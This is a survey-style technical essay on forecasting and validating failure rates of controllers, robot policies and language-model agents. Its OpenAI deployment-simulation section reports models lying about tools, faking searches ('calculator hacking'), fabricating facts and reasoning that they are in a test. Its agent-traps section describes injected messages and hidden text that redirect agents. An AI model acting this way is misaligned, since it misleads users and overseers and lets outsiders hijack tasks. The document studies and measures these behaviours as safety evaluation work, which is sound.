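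Even a tight bound predicts failures only within its horizon. In the cruise-control task, the lead car drives at 28 metres per second, and the following car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second. A following car that starts 3 metres back at the top speed closes the gap at 4 metres per second and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, so it will hit the lead car after about 0.84 seconds whatever the policy does. A bound of 0.031 for every start can therefore be correct only if the seven-step horizon ends before then. An evaluator who counted crashes over longer drives could find a rate far above 3% without contradicting the bound.

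### A cutoff before and after learning

A guarantee based on sampling avoids this heavy computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) tested a controller before an agent learned to improve it, then tested the result again. A small robot had to reach a goal while another object moved through its path. The safety rule was written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time. It required the robot to turn away in a prescribed direction whenever the object was ahead and the two were on course to come within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second.

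A run that broke the rule received a robustness score of −1. Any other run scored zero or more, with higher scores for ending near the goal and finishing quickly. The cutoff is the lowest score in 50 random runs. If more than 5% of all runs scored below some level, the chance that all 50 would reach it is less than 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. This gives 92.3% confidence that at least 95% of all runs score at or above the cutoff.

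Krasowski and colleagues first tested a hand-built controller with small random changes to its speed and turning rate, and got a cutoff of 0.276. The controller had the same cutoff without the changes. The learning agent then chose its own changes within the same limits, to reach the goal faster, and had a cutoff of 0.221 once trained. All three cutoffs are positive, so none of these runs broke the rule.

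The drop from 0.276 to 0.221 doesn't show that learning made the robot less safe, because once a run obeys the rule, its score depends only on progress and speed. Also, if two sets of 50 runs come from the same distribution, the second set has the lower minimum half the time. Up to 5% of runs may fall below the cutoff. The published examples from real robots include a run with the learned agent that scored 0.114 and a run with the original controller that scored 0.089.

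Agreement between the two tests is also much weaker than calibration, which would require a predicted failure rate and enough failures to compare with it. A controller that breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs gets through 50 runs without a violation 95% of the time, and one that breaks it in 1% of runs does so 61% of the time. Even if learning had made violations ten times as common, the second test, run after learning, would probably not have shown it. That test supports an upper bound of about 5% on the violation rate of one learned agent in one simulated task.

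That second test was still necessary because the learned agent mostly picked changes near the limits, which random changes represent poorly. If we ignore the controller's own corrections, random changes to the turning rate mostly cancel out and typically shift the robot's heading by about 0.2 degrees over a full 300-step run, while a constant change at the limit shifts it by 5.7 degrees. The first test therefore measures behaviour that differs from the final agent's, as happens when a safety critic is trained on an older policy.

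### A cautious estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound that an agent can update while it acts. The agent has several theories of its environment and doesn't know which is true. After each observation it updates each theory's posterior probability, which is how plausible the theory is given the data so far. The paper proposes predicting harm with the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, because averaging the predictions of all the theories can hide a serious risk when the correct theory currently has a low posterior probability.

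A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the standard of plausibility. With the theories in order from most to least probable, the i-th one stays in the set if

P(i | data) ≥ α · [P(1 | data) + … + P(i | data)].

The bound is the highest harm probability that any theory in the set gives. Suppose the agent on the edge considers three theories, which give push probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10% and have posterior probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. The weighted average is 1.8%. With α = 0.04, all three theories stay in the set and the bound is 10%. With α = 0.1, the third drops out and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.5, only the first remains and the bound is 1%, which is too low if the true probability is 2%.

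The main theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If it is, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set and the bound is never below the true harm probability.

The test task is an "exploding bandit". An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. The reward varies around the number of matching features with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The agent initially considers all 1,024 possible lists equally likely.

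A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails, including one that used the true list.

| Estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths |
|---|---|
| True harm probability | Near zero for low C, high at C = 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | Zero for low C, frequent for higher C |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 0 | Few, because it blocks almost every action |
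| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks an action |

For middle values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the one that averaged over theories, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Another guardrail, which used the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with α near 0.

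The first row shows that a perfect hazard estimate doesn't prevent deaths if the threshold is too high for the horizon. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps dies in 93% of episodes. To keep deaths below 5% of episodes, C would have to be about 0.2%. The low death count in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because an episode ends when the guardrail blocks all ten actions.

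Bengio and colleagues checked the bound in another 10,000 episodes, in which the agent chose actions at random and was not interrupted by guardrails or explosions. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and when α is above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than guaranteed.

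The bound's good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low, so an agent that relied on it would usually underestimate the danger of the actions most likely to kill it. This is probably because a large α often shrinks the set to the single most probable theory. Early in an episode, when there is little evidence, that theory may assign an ordinary average reward to an exceptionally rewarding action.

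The comparison uses true probabilities, so there is no noise from counting explosions. The case also favours the theory, because the true list is always among the 1,024 that the agent considers. The result supports a safe upper bound when α is very small, but that bound blocks nearly everything. It is evidence against using the bound with a large α as a forecast for dangerous actions.

### A hazard cost that fell with success

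A robot-manipulation pilot shows how a guardrail can appear to work because the robot stops performing its task. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. The pilot used tasks near a stove or candle, where the benchmark adds a penalty for every step that an object or the gripper spends too close to the hazard. The researchers tried a correction rule that moved the gripper away from the hazard.

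In a pilot by Cui and colleagues, success stayed at 48% on one task and fell from 48% to 8% on the other (p = 0.002). These figures would fit 25 paired runs in which successes fell from 12 to 2. The hazard cost on the second task also fell, but Cui and colleagues attribute this to the robot's failure to complete the task. The object started inside the costly region in 42 to 50 of the 50 starting arrangements for each task, so the robot could hardly pick it up without incurring a cost. The pilot missed a standard they had set in advance, and they did not go on to train a policy for these tasks.

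Cui and colleagues' main experiments contain a similar case. A runtime shield called AEGIS corrects a policy's actions to keep the gripper away from obstacles. On a task of placing an onion in a bowl without disturbing nearby bottles, the shield reduced the benchmark's official cost from 16.33 to 0.27 per run, but success also fell from 81.3% to 1.3%. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 20 units per success in both conditions, so the cost apparently fell because the policy rarely succeeded. Cui and colleagues attribute only 0.067 of the original 16.33 to the policy's own actions.

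Neither case tests a predicted probability, but both show why the evaluator has to report successes and timeouts as well as failures. An agent that stands still far from the edge never falls off, so a hazard of zero is correct for it. If developers report only falls, they can't distinguish this agent from one that crosses safely.

The shield also changed which failures appeared in the data. In 46 paired runs of another task, it prevented five failures and caused eight. Those eight failed runs produced 2,400 of the 2,700 failure records collected with the shield on, so a safety critic trained on these records would learn mostly about failures that the shield had caused. In a separate check on one candle task and one stove task, the shield's vision model identified the obstacle as a "black wine bottle" both times. A hazard computed for the wrong object may still produce corrections, but it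 can't be expected to predict failures near a flame.

### From simulators to real robots

A policy's failure rate in a simulator is a prediction of its failure rate on a real robot, so robotics is one of the few areas where researchers regularly compare predicted and observed failure rates. Failure here usually means not completing a task, such as putting an object in a bin, and it is common enough to count in a few dozen attempts.

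*SimFoundry* (2026) is a system that builds simulated scenes for training and testing robot policies. On two of its tasks, three policies had these failure rates:

| Task | Policy | Predicted in simulation | Observed on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | π0 | 66% | 0% |
| Stack dishware | π0.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Stack dishware | GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 60% |
| Store marker | π0 | 96% | 52% |
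| Store marker | π0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Store marker | GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 68% |

The correlation between simulated and real results is 0.88 on the first task and 0.91 on the second, and the simulator never puts two policies in the wrong order. Yet the predicted failure rates are 32 to 66 percentage points too high. The correlation doesn't reflect this error because it stays the same when every prediction is shifted by a constant or multiplied by the same factor. With only three policies, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.88 would also occur about 31% of the time if the simulated and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed.

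Other simulators have smaller errors, in both directions. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real workspace in simulation, simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than those on the robot, except in one case where they matched. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Both papers still found their simulators useful for comparing policies.

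A developer can't fix these errors with a standard correction. Even within *SO-101 Bench*, a correction fitted to the policy with the smallest gap would leave an error of 22 points for the policy with the largest. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success, but that advice would fail for *DREAM* and *SimFoundry*. Even in *SO-101 Bench*, 10 attempts succeeded in reality but failed in simulation, compared with 57 that succeeded only in simulation.

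*WorldComposer* (2026) comes closer to calibration. Across three tasks and four types of policy, its simulated success rates were close to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This is evidence that the simulation can predict success rates as well as rank policies, at least for tasks and policies like those tested. The learned world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also ranked its six policies almost perfectly. Its average ranking error was 0.002, where zero means that no pair of policies is in the wrong order.

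Small samples make some gaps between simulated and real success rates hard to interpret. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared policies saved at several stages of training. In one toy-packing task, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had declined sharply by 7,000. The simulation therefore reflected the change in the policy, but each version had only 16 to 27 evaluation episodes. At a success rate of 50%, this gives a standard error of 10 to 12 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

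Average success rates in simulation and reality can also match even when the simulator gets the causes of failure wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes comparing simulated and real results separately for changes in appearance, layout, instructions and behaviour.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a few real runs that each have a simulated counterpart. When the paired outcomes were weakly correlated, adding simulated runs did not make the estimate of real performance any more precise than using the real runs alone. The survey also describes a video-based world model whose predictions correlated at 0.86 with one policy's performance across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but underestimated its success.

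Simulation may help little when its outcomes correlate weakly with those of real runs. With unlimited simulation and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 − ρ² times its value from the real runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of paired real and simulated runs. The standard error therefore shrinks by 40% at ρ = 0.8 but by only 2% at ρ = 0.2.

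This correlation is across individual runs of one policy, so it can be low even when the simulator ranks policies well, and zero even when the simulator is perfectly calibrated. On the edge, a simulator with the correct 2% push probability but its own random gusts predicts the 18.3% failure rate exactly, yet its falls are uncorrelated with the real ones. Paired runs would then add no precision. To use the simulated 18.3%, the evaluator would have to trust the simulator's calibration, which only the real runs can test.

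## What have checks on language-model and workflow agents found?

A company that has already released a language model can test the next one on a large record of real situations, which few robot developers have. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used such a record at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with counts from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). In their test, the policy is the language model, the state is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and the horizon is a single reply.

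### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues based their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They picked user messages at random, deleted everything after each one, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned GPT-5.4's conduct, such as inventing the output of a tool. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of replies that GPT-5 Thinking labelled with it.

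After the release, the same grader labelled real GPT-5.4 replies from 12 to 26 March. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models. It left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts and counts cover only this filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The team made all its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

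### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates, covering 20 behaviours for each of three models, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ran from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published figures for that model give a log-scale correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the observed rates, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Over all 20 behaviours, the grader found 1,444 labels per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 1,222, an observed-to-expected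 ratio of 1.18, and using GPT-5.2's rates gave 1,206, a ratio of 1.20.

The simulation is worth running only if it predicts what changes from one model to the next. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in labels per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
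| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from the previous rate. But it was wrong by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was far below GPT-5.2's rate, and the real rate was three times GPT-5.2's rate. Over all 20 behaviours, the correlation between the forecast change and the actual change, again on a log scale, is 0.39. Without calculator hacking it is 0.73, though dropping the worst miss would make any forecast look better.

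When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses "challenging prompts", which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine kinds of disallowed content, which had 13 changes of that size. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and the usual test predicted 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were on extremism, where it recorded no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change.

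### The comparison with simple baselines

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. They scored both forecasts with the logarithmic penalty, averaged over replies and then over behaviours. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and the test gave p = 0.66.

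Common behaviours dominate this average. If the observed rate is o and the forecast is h, the average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one by

o · ln(o/h) + (1 − o) · ln((1 − o)/(1 − h)).

The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, which added about 105 to the total penalty per 100,000 replies. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking added only 73, because that behaviour is much rarer. These two errors together outweighed the large gain on lying about tools, and the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out. Because the comparison depends on three behaviours, it is weak evidence for either forecast. The simulation did better than the previous rates on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This pattern fits a forecast that responds to changes but has errors of its own.

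The result is fragile, since correcting one number in the registration raised p from 0.20 to 0.66. The team had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and noticed only after seeing the outcomes. The wrong number made the previous rate look like a very poor forecast.

The simulation narrowly beat the challenging prompts, with the lower penalty for six of the nine behaviours. Williams and colleagues converted results on those prompts into forecast rates by fitting a line on logarithmic scales for each behaviour, using three earlier models. They then tested the average difference in penalty by reversing the sign of the difference for each behaviour in every possible combination. In 24 of the 512 combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual result did (p = 0.047). Only 3 combinations did so in the registered version,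 but it contained an error that weakened the challenging prompts. The team found this error, too, after seeing the outcomes, and therefore says that the final result should not count as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because its users wrote different messages from GPT-5.2's users, or because the simulation did not treat the model as ChatGPT does. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Write F for the forecast rate, S for the rate in this second simulation and O for the observed rate. Then

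F/O = (F/S) · (S/O).

F and S come from the same model in the same simulated environment but with different conversation openings, or prefixes, so F/S measures the effect of the openings. S and O come from the same model with the same kind of openings, so S/O measures the effect of the simulated environment. This is like replacing the assumptions of a wrong hazard calculation one at a time.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error must have come from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. But the environment error and the remaining error sometimes partly cancelled out, so a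 better environment could make some individual forecasts worse.

This analysis needs GPT-5.4's own conversations, so it can explain a wrong forecast only after the release. The choice of old conversations can also affect the forecast. The weekly rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the most variable behaviours changed more between models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during a deployment may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

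A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make its failure rate there differ from its rate in use. This common source of error was apparently small for simulated conversations. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs in each set of traditional tests as tests.

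Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a single run may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses and tested this on about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees made with Codex, the company's coding agent. A GPT-5.4 judge compared pairs of real and simulated runs. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in these simulations were close to its real ones. This comparison tests only the simulated environment, because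 both sides used the same model and conversation openings. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no later count to compare them with.

### What the labels can show

OpenAI built the simulation, trained the models, supplied the grader and ran the comparison. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the conversations are private. Registering the forecasts publicly gives some protection against adjusting them to fit the results, and the published corrections made the method look worse. A separate problem is that the forecasts and the counts are both rates of labels from the grader, so the test measures how well one set of labels predicts another.

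If the grader misses half of all misbehaviour in both settings, the true rates are twice as high as reported, but the ratio between forecast and count is still correct. False alarms are a bigger problem because they can hide a change in the real rate. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 contain some behaviour, and the grader also flags 100 harmless ones. If the real rate doubles to 20 in the next model, the labelled rate rises only from 110 to 120, so a simulation that failed to predict the doubling would appear to be off by 8%. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect. Some labels also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and would become less reliable if future models hid their intentions there.

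The 60 pairs also come from only three closely related models, so they provide little evidence about a model that is trained very differently or that changes how people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. To estimate rarer behaviour, a developer would need something like the approach Jones and colleagues tried, which extrapolates from the most dangerous queries.

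### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers could run the same kind of forecast if public conversations were similar enough to private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for any one comparison.

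Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11, of the real rate. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000 replies, that range is about 1 to 110, which is narrow enough to separate very common behaviours from very rare ones. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though they came from models that could not have shown it.

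Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. They also report an average error of 3.6-fold for misconduct, a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. The two figures must be on different scales. A multiplicative error can't be smaller than 1, so errors 37 times as large would push the average well above 3.6. The weakness on these six behaviours is unsurprising because WildChat contains mostly short conversations without tools.

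Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had published results from Petri, an automated audit that looks for serious misconduct in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Both rankings come from tests, so their agreement doesn't show how often any of these models misbehaves in use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty.

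### Chains fitted to agents' runs

Deployment simulation predicts single replies, but an agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps and can fail at any of them. One way to predict whether a whole run will fail is to estimate a Markov chain from recorded steps and calculate the probability that it ends in failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that does this. It groups steps with similar features into a small number of states, such as planning or calling a tool. It then counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure, and adds 1 to every count so that no transition has a probability of zero.

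Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between the unfinished states, R the column of probabilities of succeeding directly from each state, and I the identity matrix. For a run that starts in state s, the probability of success within d steps is the entry for s in

(I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹R.

Replacing R with the probabilities of direct failure gives the hazard over d steps. With one unfinished state, this is the competing-hazards formula for constant probabilities of success and failure.

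To test the program, the researchers used Markov chains with some added noise to generate 400 runs for each of seven simulated agents. They fitted a chain to half the runs and compared its predicted success curve with the other half. The largest gap at any number of steps was 0.053, and the median across the seven agents was 0.048. With 200 test runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.035, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The result shows that the program can recover a chain from runs that a chain generated, but as with other circular validation, it can't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

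Another experiment in the paper shows why a matching curve would be weak evidence even with real runs. The researchers generated 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended on the previous two states, which breaks the Markov assumption. A test based on when the runs succeeded rejected none of the sets, while a test of whether including an extra past state improved the fit rejected all 15. TraceToChain therefore requires a chain to pass both tests. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves a test on real benchmark runs to future work, because such a test needs consistent descriptions of the individual steps.

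Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used real records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, from order to payment, though none came from a language model. They built a simulated agent from the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the newest 20%. In each state, which included the last recorded activity and the value of the purchase, the agent took the action that had most often come next in the older cases. Its predicted accuracy was the share of older cases in that state in which that action came next. The agent passed a step to a person if the state was rare, if past practice varied too much or if a lot of money was at stake.

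At one setting of these limits, the predicted accuracy of the agent's own steps was 67.5%, and the observed accuracy was 63.7%. The average gap across all the settings tested was 3.4 percentage points. To predict the share of whole cases with no error, Pal and Bhattacharya multiplied the accuracies along the path, counting steps passed to a person as correct. They predicted 40.4%, but the observed share was 49.6%. They therefore overestimated the accuracy of the agent's steps but underestimated the share of cases with no error.

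Both can happen because errors are concentrated in certain cases, just as falls cluster in the gusty walks when others are calm. Pal and Bhattacharya similarly argue that once a case is on a predictable route, the agent tends to keep getting it right. Correcting only the step accuracy would lower the prediction for whole cases and make it less accurate.

An "error" here means that the agent's choice differed from the next recorded activity, so a sensible alternative counts as an error and copying an employee's mistake counts as a success. The agent never faced the results of its own choices, because the test moved on to the next recorded state after every step. In real use, an agent's mistake could lead it into states that the company's records hardly cover.

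### Is the hazard constant on long tasks?

TraceToChain uses the same transition probabilities at every step, but the hazard can still change from step to step. The agent that walks one row in from the edge can't fall on its first step, and its hazard rises to 0.31% by the tenth, although the chance of a push stays at 2%. A good fit to a Markov chain would therefore not support the constant hazard that Ord proposed for long tasks. Pal and Bhattacharya's result for whole cases doesn't test a constant hazard either, because their predicted accuracy differs from state to state. Their result does show that multiplying step probabilities can give the wrong answer even when the calculation includes those differences.

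Zhao's comparison of repeated runs found no clear decline in the hazard and uncertain signs of a rise. It comes closer to a direct test but relies on tasks of different lengths. A direct test would compare the number of runs still going at each step with the number that fail at that step.

The final success rate that most evaluations report isn't enough to estimate the hazard at each step. If 18.3% of runs fail within ten steps, the hazard could have been 2% at every step, or 18.3% at the first step and zero afterwards. Separating escapes, successes and safe stops takes more detail. Bouke checked 102 agent evaluations for the information needed to estimate these competing hazards, and none had published all of it.

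### Do separate hazards add up?

A developer who has measured several dangers one at a time may want to predict how often an agent will fail when it meets them together. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this on 618 office and household tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and the like. They use "hazard" to mean a trap in the agent's surroundings. There were four:

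- a message from someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task;
- text hidden in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated;
- a request would require changes in an app that the task doesn't involve;
- a tool reports an error without saying whether the action took effect.

Each task came in a version with no traps, a separate version for each trap that fitted it, and a version with all of those traps together. Averaged over 16 language models, the agents completed 69.5% of the tasks without traps. Individually, the four traps lowered this rate by 31.8, 6.7, 15.9 and 12.9 percentage points, a total of 67.3. With all the traps present, the agents completed 31.3% of tasks, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the losses added up.

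Adding up the failures from each trap overstates the total, partly because a task can fail only once. If the traps caused failures independently, multiplying the average pass rates would give about 21%. All 16 models had higher pass rates than independence predicts. Lia and Roy Dipta conclude that different traps often cause the same tasks to fail. Another possible reason is that an agent that notices one suspicious request becomes more careful with the rest. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.5% of tasks with all the traps but only 65.2% with the out-of-scope request alone. Not every trap fitted every task, though, so these two rates may cover different tasks.

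Some failures seemed to need a combination of traps. Of the failures with all the traps present, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single trap. Lia and Roy Dipta describe this share as an upper bound, with good reason, because they compared runs attempt by attempt and random variation between runs can inflate it. Suppose a message misleads an agent 80% of the time, whether or not there are other traps. When the agent fails with all the traps present, there is a 20% chance that it resisted the same message in the matching run. They would count that as a new failure even though the traps had no effect on each other. Repeating each run many times would separate the effects of combining traps from chance, and 13 of the models have four attempts per task.

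### What counts as a failure

The same runs can have very different failure rates, depending on the definition. In Lia and Roy Dipta's runs with the unclear tool error, the right response was to check whether the action had taken effect and repeat it only if it had not. These are the shares of runs that failed by three possible standards:

| Definition of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent did not complete the task | 43.4% |
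| The agent mishandled the error | 49.7% |
| The action took effect twice | About 20% |

Many agents repeated the action without checking, but the app blocked the duplicate. If the action was a payment, the customer would care about the last row, while a developer wondering how the agent might behave in an app with weaker safeguards against duplicates would care about the second row. An evaluator who compared a predicted chance of double payment with the 49.7% would wrongly conclude that the prediction was far too low.

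The measured failure rate also depends on which runs are counted. With all the traps present, agents obeyed the message from someone other than the user in 37.1% of all runs and 46.2% of runs in which they read it. For the hidden text, the figures were 10.2% and 19.5%. Deployment decisions depend on the rate over all runs, but that rate combines how often an agent meets a trap with how it responds. Lia and Roy Dipta found that stronger agents read more of the traps. If two agents each obey half the messages they read, but one reads 60% of them and the other 98%, their failure rates over all runs are 30% and 49%.

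For chatbots, a broad definition of failure can mix harmful replies with merely poor ones. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sends the same risky request to a model many times and estimates the probability of failure per reply. A failure is any reply that the grader doesn't label safe and coherent, including gibberish and replies it could not classify. Suppose 1,000 replies include 10 harmful, 30 gibberish and 20 unclassified ones. The failure rate is 6% under this definition, but 1% if only harmful replies count. Raising the randomness of the model's word choice could increase the failure rate by producing more gibberish, even if the number of harmful replies stayed the same.
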